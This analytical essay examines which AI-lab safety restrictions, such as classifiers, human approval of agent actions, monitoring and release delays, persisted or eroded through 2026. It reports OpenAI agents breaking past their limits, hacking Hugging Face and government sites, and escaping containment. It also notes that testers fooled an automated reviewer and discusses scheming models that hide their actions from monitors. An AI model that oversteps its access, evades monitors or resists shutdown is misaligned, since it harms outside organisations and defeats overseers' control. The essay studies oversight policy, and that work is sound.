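Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for research is too recent for anyone to know whether it will last. Other restrictions have been in use for months or years, and developers' incentives suggest which of them should survive. A restriction should last when at least one of these conditions holds:

- It rarely gets in the way of paid work.
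- Buyers want it.
- The developer itself would suffer the harm it prevents.
- Rivals have to adopt it too.

A restriction will probably erode when it slows the tasks that earn the most money. Here, a restriction lasts if the developer applies it to its newest models at least as strictly as to earlier ones. It erodes if the developer narrows it, replaces it with something that interrupts users less, or makes it easier to switch off.

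| Restriction | Expectation | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifiers for weapons | Last, because few customers ask about weapons | Anthropic has used them since May 2025 and has made them much cheaper | Yes |
| Identity checks | Last, because they let developers sell risky abilities to vetted buyers | Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded them | Yes |
| Broad refusals | Erode, because they turn away paying customers | Anthropic narrowed its biology filters, but both companies tightened their cyber safeguards | Partly |
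| Human approval of agents' actions | Erodes, because agents earn most when they work without interruption | Automated review became the default in Claude Code and an option in OpenAI's Codex | Yes |
| Limits on agents' internet or system access | Erode, for the same reason | Codex still asks before going online, and OpenAI barred internet access in frontier training | Mostly no |
| Monitoring of agents | Lasts, because it seldom interrupts work and the developer also suffers when its agents break into other systems | OpenAI greatly expanded it, but only after a serious attack | Yes, but late |
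| Delay before release | Erodes, because a model earns most while it is new | OpenAI and Anthropic both announced delays, mostly of a few weeks | No |

Such expectations are easier to write in December 2026, when the outcomes are known, than they would have been two years earlier. A match is therefore weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be, and the mismatches are more informative than the matches.

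### Where the expectations fail

Anthropic narrowed its biology filters about two months after it launched Fable, as one would expect of a company that was turning away scientists. But Fable's cybersecurity filters were stricter when it returned in July from a government-ordered suspension, and OpenAI also tightened its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt work unrelated to security.

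Government pressure on both companies probably explains much of the difference. A developer loses fewer customers over a strict filter when its main rival has had to tighten its own. But both companies say they want to block less legitimate work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic promised in July to get better within weeks at telling misuse from ordinary requests, so the restrictions may just be taking longer to erode.

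The expectation about agents' access was wrong for the simpler reason that the limits interfere with their work less than one might think. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that restricts which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of OpenAI's own use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The limit affected only the other 720, though the share varies with the kind of work. The sandbox therefore met the first condition for lasting better than the table assumed.

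### How coding agents came to ask less often

Human approval is a much bigger obstacle to agents' work. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so frequent approval requests add up.

When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* on March 24, 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before every file change and command. Many users had stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and that anyone tired of clicking could turn off all the prompts with a setting whose name included the word "dangerously". An Anthropic study from February, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), had already found that experienced users increasingly let Claude run without manual approval.

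In auto mode, a classifier checks riskier actions before they run, while routine ones such as reading files go ahead without a check. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user.

By the summer, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt switched off. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview, then opened it to all users on July 10. On August 14 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow.

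OpenAI introduced a similar system, Auto-review, in April. Until then, Codex users could either approve each action that reached outside the sandbox or give the agent full access to their computer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests for approval made people less safe, because frustrated users chose full access or wrote rules that allowed almost any action. With Auto-review, a second AI agent judges each request. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 actions. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

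If a person spent 30 seconds on each request, 720 approvals would take six hours and three would take 90 seconds. That difference determines whether a customer can leave an agent running overnight.

OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to change the default. OpenAI's *Permission modes* still recommends asking for approval for most tasks, and desktop app users have to enable the looser modes in settings. But *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had removed both a shortcut for running with few interruptions and the strictest ask-first policy from the command-line version.

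### Did users lose any protection?

To compare its classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

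The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, so human approval would have added less than one percentage point.

This is strong evidence against approval by someone who clicks "yes" all day, but much weaker evidence against careful review. The testers were working on a practice project and had nothing to lose if it went wrong. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the result, since it reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The company was more modest in March, when it reported that its classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It also conceded then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

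Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Automated review probably prevents more accidents than the approvals most people were actually giving. But a trick that fools one copy of a classifier will probably fool every copy, whereas distracted people make different mistakes. Testers at OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

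Human approval has lasted best where a mistake would have serious consequences for the person giving it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before taking an action that a connected app labels as destructive. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work.

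### Monitoring after the July attack

Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored its agents only in the work it considered most dangerous. This monitoring did not cover the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

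OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, about 20 times the relative overhead of Anthropic's narrow weapons classifier. OpenAI evidently accepts an expensive safeguard when its own networks are at risk.

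OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers when it launched Astra. If the monitor flags an agent as possibly exceeding its authority, it can pause the task and prompt a ChatGPT or Codex user to review it, while a task running through the API stops. This restores some human approval, but only for actions the monitor flags.

How long the monitoring stays this strict will depend partly on how often it stops harmless work. After an earlier problem with a long-running internal model, OpenAI suspended staff access and restored it with a deliberately cautious monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then adjusted the monitor to interrupt less, without weakening it. Outsiders can't check whether the adjustment weakened the monitor.

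Monitoring also only helps if someone can act on an alert. In a September incident, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### Would a developer switch off a model it caught misbehaving?

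The most drastic restriction is to stop using a model altogether. Doing so after catching the model trying to escape, which Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls "catch-then-shut-down", seems like the least a developer should do.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubts that developers would do it. His essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024) imagines a company whose AI does most of its research and then appears to try to escape. Shlegeris expects the company's leaders to resist switching it off for three reasons:

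1. The evidence is open to dispute. Sceptics can call the attempt a fluke, or say that the model was imitating something in its training data.
2. The company depends on the model. Switching it off would be like sending most of the staff home.
3. Rivals would carry on with models that may be just as dangerous, so stopping might cost the company its lead without making the world much safer.

The second reason becomes stronger as models improve, because a company needs more convincing evidence of danger to switch off a more useful model. Suppose the evidence makes a company expect to lose $50 million a week if it keeps running a model. It would switch off a model worth $5 million a week, but on the same evidence it would keep running one worth $500 million a week.

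Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* concludes that safety researchers should prepare for developers who knowingly deploy scheming models, which secretly work against their developers. It adds that such a developer might at least spend far more on reducing the risk.

The main reply is that a company can't always keep such evidence to itself. If an agent harms people outside the company, they may go public, and courts and regulators can then make it more expensive to keep the model than to withdraw it. Employees can do the same by leaving. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety non-profit Fathom, said that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused some of its work in August.

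### What OpenAI did after its agents' break-ins

Several times in 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the limits the company had set for them and entered, or tried to enter, other organisations' systems without permission. The table lists OpenAI's main responses.

| Model or activity | What OpenAI did | Was it on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Research model mainly responsible for the July attack | Deactivated it and locked away its weights | No |
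| GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part | Kept it on sale | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks | Not yet |
| Largest planned training run | Held it back until August 28 | Not yet |
| GPT-6 Astra, which took no part | Slowed its development, then launched it on September 3 | Not yet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Decided not to release it | No |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Paused in late September, resumed in October | No, internal work |

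OpenAI paused a lot of work but didn't take any product off the market. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer-facing products continued, and the company said the July attack hadn't affected the availability of its products. According to OpenAI (2026), the model it locked away was a prototype it had never meant to sell.

This is what we would expect from Shlegeris's second reason, but there is also a good safety argument, unrelated to revenue, for keeping GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. The agents had been running in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later repeated those test conditions and reported that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Withdrawing the product might therefore have prevented very little harm.

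The first reason fits less well. Nobody disputed the evidence once the attack was public. The problem was that the company had missed it earlier. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance, and the company restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour.

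Rivals didn't stop OpenAI from pausing either. Days before OpenAI announced the August measures, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But OpenAI's pauses were short, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on both "market pressures" and how hard it is to check a model's alignment. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives increasingly thought they couldn't slow down safely on their own.

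### The cost and length of the delays

OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

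OpenAI kept at least part of this promise at a commercially bad time, with a major model nearly ready and a share sale ahead. But it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying customers within days. That was less than four weeks after the August announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile begun rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

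The lost sales may have cost OpenAI much more than the investigation. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI was taking in about $770 million a week that quarter. If Astra had increased that by 10%, a figure invented for illustration, a four-week delay would have cost about $300 million in revenue. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date, so the delay may have been shorter than four weeks.

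OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, a company can give up one version more easily when another can replace it.

OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after more incidents. WGAU's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reports that it expected to pause again. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved in the latest escape, but planned a new run to replace it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the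 company then restarted training and internal use of its most advanced models.

Courts and regulators can't have caused the first pause directly, because California didn't sue until November. OpenAI may still have acted in July partly because it expected legal or regulatory action. A Senate investigation was under way by the second pause, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has drawn attention to a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. But President Trump said that week that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

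The July break-in at Hugging Face became public quickly because the company noticed it and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. When OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website in June, the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Outside pressure will therefore restrain a developer most when someone else can detect the harm.

None of this fully tests Shlegeris's argument. He imagines a company that catches a model trying to escape but can't replace it, and no developer is yet known to have been in that position. OpenAI could lock away its prototype because it had other models of similar ability.

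### Decisions that nobody announced

The public learned about OpenAI's prototype because it attacked another company. If it had behaved just as badly inside OpenAI's own network and OpenAI had quietly shelved it, few people would have heard of it.

Outsiders may therefore undercount the dangerous models that developers have abandoned. Developers have some reason to publicize their restraint, since it reassures customers and regulators, but doing so also reveals their progress to rivals and invites questions about what went wrong. A company may prefer to say that a model wasn't good enough, or to say nothing.

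The same secrecy can hide the weakening of restrictions. A developer can loosen a classifier, shorten a round of tests or give an internal agent wider access without changing its published policies. Users complain when a stricter filter blocks their work, but hardly anyone complains when a filter lets more through, so complaints and news reports are a poor guide to whether restrictions are getting weaker overall. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could track these changes better, provided they can see abandoned models as well as released ones and are free to publish their findings.
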